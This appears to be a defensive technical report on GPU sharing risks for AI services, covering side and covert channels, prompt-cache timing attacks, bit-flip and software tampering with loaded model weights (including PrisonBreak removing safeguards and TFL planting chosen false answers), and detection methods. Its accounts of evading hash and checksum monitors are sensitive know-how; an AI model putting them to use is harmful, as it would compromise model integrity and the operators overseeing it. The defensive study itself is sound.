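Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine contains most attacks that begin with a software flaw, such as container escapes. But tenants on the same GPU can still learn about each other without such a flaw. One tenant may find data that another left in the chip, or notice that its own work slows down when the other's program is running. Owners share GPUs anyway, because a small model leaves most of a large GPU idle.

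### What each way of sharing leaves in common

By default, programs sharing an NVIDIA GPU take turns using the whole chip for short time slices. Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead runs GPU kernels from several processes at once. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) warns cloud providers not to use MPS between customers, because it merges their work into one GPU context, roughly equivalent to a single CPU process, and does not stop one customer's errors from affecting the others. Virtual GPUs divide the memory among guests but let them take turns on the compute units.

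Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the GPU hardware into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own compute units, memory controllers and part of the level-2 cache, the fast memory that all compute units normally share. Customers of a single inference server share the most resources, although they can only send prompts.

| Way of sharing | What a tenant has alone | What remains common |
|---|---|---|
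| Taking turns | Its address space; the whole chip during its time slice | Compute units, caches, memory chips, the driver |
| Virtual GPU | A share of the memory; its own guest and driver | Compute units, translation caches, the manager program on the host |
| Processes side by side | Very little | Nearly everything, including the effects of a crash |
| MIG partition | Compute units, part of the level-2 cache, memory controllers | The last translation cache, the PCIe link, and the driver if tenants are in containers |
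| One inference server | An account | The weights, the request queue and, by default, cached prompts |

All of these arrangements leak. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) exploits time slicing, and Jin, Guo and Zhang spy on virtual GPUs from another virtual machine. Tenants who share memory chips may also try Rowhammer.

### Data left behind by the previous program

Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast *local memory*, where a kernel keeps values it needs repeatedly. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes GPUs that did not clear this memory before the next kernel started. A program that read the memory without first writing to it received the previous program's values, even across container boundaries. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs.

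In a test on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attack could read 5.5 MB at each GPU call, which is all the local memory in the card's 84 compute units, at 64 KB each. A single query to a language model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 MB.

Researchers reconstructed a language model's answer by reading the victim's data from the accelerator's local memory. The attacker first recognises a public model from fragments of its weights and downloads a copy. The input to the model's last layer takes only about 4 KB, so it fits in local memory, and the attacker can use it with the downloaded weights to compute the next word. The reconstructed text had a few missing, repeated or slightly wrong words. The attack program had to run at the same time as the victim's, and the researchers had replaced one routine in the inference program with a more typical version that keeps the last layer's input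 in local memory.

| Maker | Affected | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Still affected; AMD was looking into fixes |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes | New firmware fixed some devices |
| Imagination | Some chips | Fixed in driver kit 23.3, released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | No, according to the makers | No fix needed |
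| Intel | No leak found in tests | No reply |

Clearing the memory protects a tenant's data only if no other tenant's program can run first. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared it in a separate GPU kernel, so an attacker's program could run between the victim's work and the clearing. Trail of Bits therefore wants GPU makers to combine the two into one uninterruptible step. Users can add the clearing to their own GPU kernels, but much of the code they run is in libraries they can't easily change.

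### Leaks through contention

Tenants who share a cache push each other's entries out of it. A program can detect this by timing its own memory accesses, and so learn something about its neighbour. In a *side channel*, the victim behaves normally and the attacker only measures. A *covert channel* also needs a sender inside the victim's program, perhaps in a compromised library. The sender can pass data to a neighbouring tenant even if the victim has blocked all outbound network connections.

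Zhang, Allen and colleagues built a covert channel between MIG partitions. The GPU keeps recently used page-table entries in several levels of translation cache, and MIG did not partition the last level. Accesses took less than 850 clock cycles if the translation was cached and usually more than 1,250 if it was not. The sender used this difference to signal zeros and ones. On an A100 rented from a commercial cloud, the channel carried 31 kilobits per second with about 0.2 percent errors. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 8 milliseconds to steal and the firm's 140 GB of weights about 413 days.

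They also tried a side channel, which needs no sender. By watching the shared cache during the first 30 seconds of training, they identified with 100 percent accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using. They called this result preliminary.

Separate GPUs can also leak information if one can read the other's memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a server with eight P100 GPUs connected by NVLink. When a program reads memory on another GPU, that GPU's cache stores the data, so the program can disturb the cache remotely. The resulting covert channel carried 3.95 MB per second with 1.3 percent errors, fast enough to copy the firm's weights in about ten hours. Used as a side channel, the cache revealed which application was running and how many neurons a small network had in its hidden layer. The attacker was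 an ordinary user who could start programs on one or more of the GPUs.

A provider can prevent this attack by blocking access to other tenants' GPU memory, but traffic on the links between GPUs may still leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) sent more than 70 kilobits per second between two GPUs by causing congestion on NVLink. They also found leakage between virtual machines on Google Cloud and used it to spy on Blender, a 3D graphics program.

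### Guessing other users' prompts

On a shared inference server, an attacker can learn parts of other customers' prompts without running any code there. The attacker sends a guess and times the reply. If the guess matches the opening of a cached prompt, the first token arrives sooner.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why this works across tenants. The server splits a prompt into blocks and computes a key for each by hashing its tokens together with the previous key:

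key₀ = hash(block₀), keyⱼ = hash(keyⱼ₋₁, blockⱼ)

Nothing in this calculation depends on who sent the prompt, so the same opening text gives every tenant the same keys.

The attack suits short secrets in a predictable place, such as a name in a standard form. Suppose the secret is a six-digit number, stored as two three-digit tokens. If the server can match one token at a time, the attacker needs at most 1,000 guesses for each token, or 2,000 in total. If the server matches only whole blocks and both tokens are in the same block, the attacker may need a million guesses. Long passages of original text are much harder to guess with either kind of matching.

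In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured when the timing difference is large enough to exploit. They tested vLLM on A100 and H100 GPUs with models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. At one request per second, the difference was negligible for the smallest model but grew with model size and the length of the shared text. The 70-billion-parameter model, running on two H100s, was among the most exposed.

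They also estimate that up to 52.5 percent of the secrets in collections of real prompts are recoverable. They got that figure by having a language model fill in hidden words, without using timing, so it measures how guessable the secrets are and not how often the whole attack succeeds.

### Recent attacks on Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA redesigned MIG for the Hopper generation, partly to support confidential computing. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) confirmed on an H100 that one partition cannot push out another's entries in the level-2 cache, but found a different leak. Whenever a program launches a GPU kernel, the GPU issues *memory barriers*, which keep memory operations in order and slightly delay certain reads in every other partition.

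An attacker who times such reads can tell when a neighbour launches GPU kernels. Each language model has its own pattern of launches, so the researchers could identify which of 20 models was running with about 94 percent accuracy. For one model with 1.3 billion parameters, they also determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens in 97.4 percent of cases. The attack also worked on an H200. It failed on the older A30 and A100, where launches do not cause these barriers.

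*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and an Arm processor in one module. Hardware counters record which parts of main memory the GPU uses most, and the driver moves those parts into GPU memory. All partitions share the 256 counters and the driver. The researchers used the counters to send data between partitions at 8,500 bits per second, with a 1.5 percent error rate.

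Researchers timed how long the driver took to move their own data and used the timings to identify which of 20 language models a neighbouring tenant was running, with about 94 percent accuracy. They also estimated the number of tokens a small model processed, with an average error of 4.6. The same method identified programs running on the CPU with up to 89 percent accuracy, so even a tenant who does not use the GPU is exposed.

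NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The attack needs shared counters and a shared driver but not shared NVLink, so the second reason does not rule it out. The first reason is fair for a tenant running a well-known public model, but less convincing for a hospital, for example, where the choice of model and the length of answers may indicate what kind of case staff are working on.

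### On a busy production system

Most of these attacks do worse outside the laboratory, but by very different amounts:

- **Translation cache.** Another tenant's training run had no measurable effect. When the victim's own partition was training a network, the rate fell to 25 kilobits per second. Zhang, Allen and colleagues explain that ordinary programs rarely use the last level. However, *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports severe contention there, so other workloads might create more noise.
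- **Memory barriers.** The covert version peaked at 1.57 kilobits per second on a quiet GPU and 0.77 with two busy neighbours. Batching hurts the side channel more. If the victim answers several prompts together, the attacker may see a set of answer lengths but can't tell which belongs to which prompt.
- **Page movement.** The PAGE404 researchers trained their classifier on one cloud and tested it on another. Accuracy fell to 72 percent, still far above the 5 percent expected from guessing among 20 models.
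- **Cached prompts.** As the request rate rises, waiting time hides the benefit of the cache, and at high rates Pennas and colleagues could hardly distinguish hits from misses. Faster GPUs also narrow the gap. An attacker can still wait for a quiet hour.

LeftoverLocals and prompt guessing reveal text. The other side channels reveal which software or model is running and how much work it does. The covert channels can carry any data, but only after the attacker has planted a sender.

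### What confidential computing closes

NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents most of these leaks only because it normally gives one guest a whole GPU. Encryption helps little, since the attacker measures timing and doesn't need to read the data. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that NVIDIA's threat model excludes advanced side-channel attacks.

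| Leak | With confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Leftover data | Closed between guests, because the GPU wipes its memory before releasing it; clearing between programs inside one guest is a separate matter |
| Translation cache and memory barriers under MIG | Closed if one guest has the whole GPU; untested for a confidential partition |
| Counters and driver on the GH200 | Closed if one tenant has the whole module; untested for a confidential partition |
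| Caches and links of connected GPUs | Closed to other tenants with Protected PCIe; otherwise it depends on how the provider separates the links |
| Cached prompts | Open, because the inference server inside the guest creates the difference in timing |

NVIDIA describes confidential MIG partitions in its documentation as protected from cache attacks. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test this because, when they wrote their paper, NVIDIA had not released the driver for using MIG with confidential computing. Their results on ordinary partitions give buyers good reason to ask for such a test before buying.

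### Choosing how much to share

Stronger separation leaves more hardware idle. The table shows this for a tenant whose model needs 12 GB of memory on a server with eight 80 GB H100s. The last row assumes that other tenants use the rest of the memory.

| What the tenant gets | Memory left idle | Main leaks to other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole machine | 98% | None through the GPUs |
| One whole GPU | 85% | Links between GPUs, shared parts of the host |
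| A quarter of a GPU, as a MIG partition | 40% | Which model runs, length of answers, covert channels |
| A process on a shared GPU | Almost none | All the contention leaks, leftover data on some chips, crashes |

A dedicated machine makes sense for a tenant whose neighbours might put great effort into an attack. For other confidential work, a dedicated GPU is a reasonable minimum. GPU partitions suit departments of one company, or customers who don't mind if others learn which model they use. Processes should share an unpartitioned GPU only if their owners would trust each other with their data.

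Whichever arrangement the operator chooses, it has to clear the GPU's local and main memory before giving the GPU to another tenant. Main memory may still hold weights and cached conversations. An H100 can write roughly 3 TB per second, so overwriting its 80 GB takes about 30 milliseconds, a negligible delay between jobs. To test the clearing, the operator can fill the memory with a known pattern, end the job, and search for the pattern from the next tenant's session. Tenants who take turns many times a second depend on the hardware and driver to do the clearing.

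An inference server also needs a separate prompt cache for each customer. The usual method adds a secret value, called a salt, to the first block's hash. Each block's hash depends on the one before, so a different salt changes every hash, and one customer's prompts can no longer match another's cached blocks.

Separating customers slows responses because the server has to recompute common prompt openings for each one. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separation raised the median wait for the first token by about 45 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. The wait grew several times longer for smaller models under heavier load.

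Two research systems try to avoid this loss of cache reuse. CacheSolidarity separates only text that several users have reused suspiciously, and it achieved up to 70 percent more cache reuse than full separation. Mirage keeps the shared cache but delays the reply when someone tries many different continuations of the same sensitive text, so that a hit looks like a miss. It does not delay the first few guesses. Both systems are promising, but a salt is easier to check and does not depend on recognising an attack.

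### On the rented server

The firm rents a whole B200, so no other tenant shares the chip. A partition would not work anyway, because even half of the GPU's 183 GB is too small for 140 GB of weights. Other tenants may be using the other seven GPUs in the server. The firm's model sends nothing over NVLink, so they could learn little about it from traffic there, but the firm should ask the provider to confirm that no other tenant's GPU can read its GPU's memory. Renting all eight GPUs would remove the remaining risk but leave seven idle, which is hard to justify for this service.

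The firm's own customers are the more likely spies, because they share one inference server and the model is large enough to make cached prompts easy to detect. The firm should give each customer a separate cache salt so that customers can't reuse each other's cached prompts. If every conversation starts with 2,000 tokens of standing instructions, each customer's copy takes about 0.66 GB at 0.33 MB per token, so 20 active customers need 13 GB of the 43 GB of memory left after loading the weights. That fits but leaves less room for long conversations.

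The firm can check the result by sending a long new prompt from one test account and then the same prompt from another, during the hour when traffic is lowest. If the second account gets its first token noticeably sooner, the customers still share a cache.

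## Detecting changes to a loaded model or a training run

The firm's rented B200 may run the same model for weeks, but most of the checks described so far happen only once, when the guest starts or the weights load. An attacker who gets in after those checks can still change the weights, so the firm also needs a way to detect changes while the model runs.

### What a check at loading time leaves open

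Publishers sign models so that users can tell whether anyone has altered the files. NVIDIA lists the hash of every file in a manifest, including the weights, configuration and tokeniser, and signs the whole bundle just before publication. The firm that downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If a single bit of the 140 GB differs, the comparison fails.

Once the inference server has copied the weights into GPU memory, it no longer needs the files, so the signature covers only a copy on disk that does not affect the model's answers. Attestation leaves a similar gap because its measurements date from start-up and often omit programs that the guest starts later.

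Software that monitors the running machine can help, but an attacker who controls the operating-system kernel can mislead it. Many Linux monitoring tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that Linux verifies these programs only when they load, and that a compromised program can feed false data to the tools that depend on it. A continuous attestation framework from MITRE, a US research organisation, treats the state of the running system as a separate layer above the hardware and the loaded software.

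### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, which shows what an attacker could do with this gap. Garland (2026) reports in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA was a partner in the work.

The attack assumes the attacker already has privileged access to the machine. International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights) or standing instructions after verification. Eclypsium calls the result an "integrity gap" between the verified model and the one in use. Geller (2026) writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the host is the easiest target, but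 that firmware, management processors and other devices could also provide a way in.

Eclypsium researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and changed its answers in two cases, according to 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. It tested the attack on NVIDIA's platform but says other hardware is vulnerable too.

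NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block such attack paths. The claim about protections is largely right for a hostile host if the operator has turned on confidential mode, but not for an attacker inside the guest.

Both companies have a commercial interest. Eclypsium sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and management controllers in AI data centres, and NVIDIA sells the hardware with the protections. According to 何, two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA. The demonstration is good evidence that someone with enough access can change particular answers quickly. It provides little evidence of how often attackers get that access, and the one-minute figure excludes the time needed to break in.

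An attacker inside the inference server could do the same. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. The module used *rank-one model editing*, which adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix to change the model's answers. Their company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that can expose this module by linking each GPU kernel launch to the Python code responsible. A Rowhammer attack or a write from the host would not produce such a launch from the server's own code. Stealthium is still researching how to detect the changed weights themselves.

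### How few changes are enough

An attacker with full write access can alter any number of weights, but one who relies on Rowhammer may be able to flip only a few bits. Researchers have therefore looked for the smallest change that achieves a given effect.

Research on image classifiers showed that which bits an attacker flips matters far more than how many. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 to 0.1 percent by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A team including some of the same researchers later used 27 flips to make a ResNet-18 label every picture of a hen as a goose.

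Language models can be vulnerable to such changes, although many people expected their size and redundancy to protect them. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) compares five attacks that demonstrate this vulnerability. The table gives the attacks' results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each range covers two number formats.

| Attack | Flips | Reading test | Arithmetic test | General-knowledge test | Produces chosen false answers |
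|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| GenBFA | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| SilentStriker | 50 | 0–5% | 4–8% | 8–13% | No |
| PrisonBreak | 50 | 42–46% | 59–60% | 61–67% | No |
| TFL | 13–14 | 54–56% | 65–75% | 36–37% | Yes |

SBFA and GenBFA make a model produce obvious nonsense. SilentStriker makes the answers wrong but keeps the language fluent, and PrisonBreak removes safeguards. TFL makes the model give false answers to selected questions. The questions tested were about the name of the first US president and the name of the highest mountain. TFL succeeded on all three models tested, with three or four bit flips on Qwen3-8B and seven on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

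Believable false answers took fewer flips than unrelated ones. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Making it answer with an unrelated name, "Sakiko", took eight. Unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and reduced the model's arithmetic score to 60 percent, compared with 81 percent after the attack with believable answers.

The researchers describe TFL's side effects as small, but in their own table, all three models scored 15 to 30 percentage points lower on general knowledge after TFL than after PrisonBreak. If the researchers scored both attacks the same way, TFL did considerable damage outside its two target questions, and a general-knowledge test might expose it.

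Two questions are also little evidence of how well an attacker could control a model. The attacker has to know the weights and run code on the same machine as the model. The hardware tests used 8 GB of DDR3 memory, an old type, and a single 8 GB DDR4 module. Neither could hold even the smallest of these models at two bytes per weight, and nobody has shown the same attack on a model in a data-centre GPU's memory.

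Some of these conditions may not last. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a bit-flip attack that steers a language model without knowledge of its weights, gradients or data. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) warns that models that also process images often reuse an openly available language model, so the same weakness could affect several products.

### Altering a training run

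If the firm fine-tunes its model, it can't compare the weights with a fixed hash, because each step changes them on purpose. In the simplest form of training, a step is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

An attacker can interfere with a training run in three places. If they alter a *batch* of training data, the GPUs compute a correct gradient from false examples. If they alter the *gradient*, the weights are updated incorrectly even though the data is sound. If they alter a *checkpoint*, the run loads the altered weights the next time it restarts from that checkpoint.

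GPUs that train a model together usually average their gradients, which limits what one compromised GPU can do unnoticed. If all the gradients are about the same size, an attacker who controls one of eight GPUs has to change its gradient by 8 percent of that size to shift the average by 1 percent. With one of 1,000 GPUs, the change has to be ten times the normal gradient size, which is easy to see if the operator compares the gradients before averaging them. An attacker who alters the average afterwards, or the training data for every GPU, avoids this check.

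A hardware fault can corrupt the same numbers an attacker would target, but its errors aren't aimed at a particular result. It may produce one extremely large value or a small error that makes no difference. An attacker would keep each change within the normal range and push the values in the same direction over many steps. Monitoring for sudden jumps therefore works better against faults than against attacks.

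Repeating a suspicious step on another machine helps identify the cause. If the result changes, a faulty chip or an altered gradient is the likely cause. If it stays the same, the problem may be in the batch or the checkpoint, because the second machine would have used the same bad inputs. The operator then has to compare the hashes of those inputs with hashes recorded earlier.

### Silent errors in large runs

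*Silent data corruption* means that hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected this to affect training every week or two. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, and attributed six of them, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption.

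If all those GPUs ran throughout, Meta detected about one such error per 3.5 million GPU-hours. A week of fine-tuning on eight GPUs takes 1,344 GPU-hours, so at the same rate the firm would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of encountering an error. The true risk is probably higher, because Meta could count only the errors it noticed. The risk also varies between chips, and a firm that rents a faulty one may see errors repeatedly.

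Silent errors are easy to miss because the *loss*, the usual measure of training progress, may look normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined training on machines that produce these errors. Wrong values were rare on average, though some differed from the correct ones by large factors. The loss stayed similar to that of a correct run, but the weights drifted away, and different machines ended up with different models.

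Two groups have tested ways to catch the harmful errors:

- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for the signs that faults leave, such as short spikes in the loss or the gradient. Their method flags a suspicious update and computes the step again. It limited the damage on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.
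- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the location of a fault matters when the model processes its input. Faults in the calculation that determines how strongly tokens influence one another caused lasting deviations. Their system repeats that calculation and adds checks elsewhere, which slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. With injected faults, training stayed close to a normal run.

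Xia and colleagues used models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, so neither study shows how well these methods work at 70 billion parameters. Both studies also address accidents rather than attacks. An attacker who knows the thresholds can try to stay below them. Recomputing a step on the same faulty GPU may also repeat the error.

### Comparing ways to detect a change

The methods below differ most in what they trust. A check that runs on the compromised machine may report whatever the attacker wants.

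| Method | Detects | Misses | Cost | Has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated weight hashes | Any changed bit in the weights | Altered GPU code or instructions to the model; changes that the attacker reverses before the next check | At least 21 milliseconds per check on two H100s | The GPU, its driver and the hashing program |
| Known test prompts | Broad damage from any cause | Changes that affect only other prompts | A few extra requests | The connection to the model, and the secrecy of the prompts |
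| Arithmetic checksums | Wrong calculations and many changed weights | Small errors that look like rounding; false inputs | Little extra arithmetic, but new GPU kernels | The stored checksums and the code that compares them |
| Recomputation on other hardware | Changes that affect the repeated work | Everything outside the sample; faults that both machines share | In proportion to the sample | The second machine and its copy of the model |
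| Signed checkpoints | Changes to a saved file | Errors before signing or after loading | One hash per file | The signing machine and its key |

**Hashes.** Suppose the firm had split its model across two H100s, with 70 GB of weights on each. An H100 can read its memory at up to 3.35 TB per second, so one pass over the weights takes at least:

70 GB / 3,350 GB per second = 0.021 seconds

Both GPUs can do this at once, so reading the whole model also takes 21 milliseconds. Computing a cryptographic hash adds time, but even if a check took ten times as long as the reading alone, one check a minute would use 0.35 percent of the GPUs' time.

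The firm shouldn't check only a small sample of the weights, because a check that reads 1 percent of them has a 1 percent chance of finding a single flipped bit. The firm also needs a reference hash of the weights as they are stored in GPU memory, because the inference server may rearrange or compress them during loading. It can compute this hash on a trusted machine running the same software version.

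The checks should come at unpredictable times, or an attacker could restore the weights just before each one. If they are random and on average *T* seconds apart, a change that lasts *d* seconds escapes them all with probability:

chance of escaping = e^(−*d*/*T*)

With one check a minute on average, a change that lasts five minutes has a 0.7 percent chance of going undetected, while one that lasts ten seconds has an 85 percent chance.

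A compromised host can defeat even a complete hash. The firm can stop the host from returning an old correct value by including a new random number in each calculation. But an attacker who has changed 13 bits can save the 13 original values and supply them whenever the hashing program reads those locations. The host could also use the page tables to direct the program to a clean copy. Confidential mode prevents both attacks unless the host can break into the guest or the attacker already has root access there.

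The firm should hash the GPU code as well, to catch altered instructions like the one in the GPUBreach attack. The key-value cache changes constantly, so it has no fixed reference value.

The firm can regularly run test prompts and compare the model's output with recorded correct answers. This would quickly reveal a collapse in accuracy like the one GPUHammer caused, but may miss a change aimed at one subject. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95 percent chance of including an affected one. An average score can also hide the effect. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* concludes that a drop in accuracy does not fully describe what a bit flip does.

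A more sensitive test compares the numbers behind the words. The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a score by multiplying a weight matrix by an internal vector, and TFL's main results came from changes to this layer alone. If one weight in a token's row changes by δ, and *h* is the number it multiplies, then:

change in the token's score = δ × *h*

Changing a loaded model's weights shifts the scores it assigns to possible next tokens on almost every prompt, but the text stays the same unless a different token scores highest. A firm that records these scores may notice a change even if all its test answers still read correctly. It has to allow for small differences in the scores, because GPUs can round differently when they process several requests together.

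**Arithmetic checksums.** Suppose a layer has the weights 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and 4 in its second, and receives the inputs 5 and 6. Its outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The sums of the two weight columns, 4 and 6, predict the same total:

4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56

If the weight 2 changes to 3, the outputs become 23 and 39, which add up to 62, while the stored column sums still predict 56. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, computing the predicted sum adds as much work as one more row, or 0.012 percent, and the check must also add up the outputs.

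Plain column sums are suitable for detecting accidental changes, but an attacker can keep a column's sum the same by raising one weight in it and lowering another by the same amount. The operator can make this much harder by multiplying each row by a random number before adding, provided the attacker can't read those numbers.

**Recomputation.** A second server can check an answer with less computation than it would need to generate one. It reads the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass and tests whether each token was a plausible choice for the original model. This works even if an attacker fully controls the first machine, as long as the attacker can't alter the copies the firm receives or tell which answers it will check.

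If the firm repeats 1 percent of its answers on a second server, it has a 95 percent chance of checking at least one affected answer after an attack has affected about 300. An attack on a single customer might never affect that many. The second server also receives customers' prompts, so it needs the same protection as the first.

**Signed checkpoints.** A checkpoint's signature should also cover the step number, the hash of the previous checkpoint and a list of the data used in between, so that an attacker can't replace one file or restore an old one without breaking the sequence. If training needs 14 bytes per parameter, including optimiser state, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is 980 GB. At 2 GB per second per processor core, 64 cores can hash it in about eight seconds. The signature doesn't show that the training was free of tampering, because a compromised machine can sign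 a bad checkpoint.

For its inference service, the firm should hash the weights frequently and recompute a small sample of answers on a separate attested server. Hashing takes little compute and catches a flipped bit before it affects an answer. Recomputation covers changes outside the weights and does not depend on the suspect machine's own report.

### Responding to an alarm

The firm should move customers to a clean copy of the model on another server before investigating. Reloading the weights on the same machine would remove the symptom, but it would also overwrite the evidence and leave the attacker's access in place.

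Restarting the affected server would erase the GPU's memory, so the firm should first cut the server off from customers and the key service, then save the logs, memory-error counts and altered parts of the weights. The provider can't copy a confidential guest's memory for the firm, so the guest image needs to include a tool that can do this from the start. The tool should encrypt everything it saves to a key the firm holds elsewhere, or an attacker could easily use it to steal the model.

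Separate hashes for small blocks make the search much faster. With blocks of 64 MB, the firm's model has about 2,200 of them, and the list of hashes takes only 70 KB. The firm can compare a mismatched block with a clean copy to see exactly which bits differ:

- A single changed bit and a rise in corrected memory errors suggest failing memory or Rowhammer.
- Changes throughout one weight matrix suggest that software wrote them.
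- The same change on every server points to the stored model, the loading software or an attacker with access to all of them.

The firm should treat even a single flipped bit as an attack until it has ruled that out. The flip may well be an accident, but one flip was enough to change a chosen answer in the TFL tests.

The firm also has to work out which answers it can no longer trust. The change could have happened at any time since the last clean check, so every answer sent since then is in doubt. A service that produces 2,500 tokens a second, with an average answer of 500 tokens, sends five answers a second. Checking every minute leaves 300 answers in doubt, while checking once a day leaves 432,000. The firm can run the saved prompts through a clean copy of the model and warn customers whose answers differ in substance. If it doesn't keep prompts, it can only warn everyone who used the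 service in that period.

Before returning the server to use, the firm should replace every password and key the guest held and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. If memory errors are the likely cause, it should ask for a different GPU.

After an alarm in a training run, the newest checkpoint may not be safe. The firm has to go back to a checkpoint from before the earliest possible change, verify its signature and the training data used after it, and repeat the training steps on other hardware. It should therefore keep checkpoints for at least as long as a change might go unnoticed. If the firm checks its runs by recomputation once a week but deletes checkpoints after three days, it may have no clean checkpoint left when it finds a problem.
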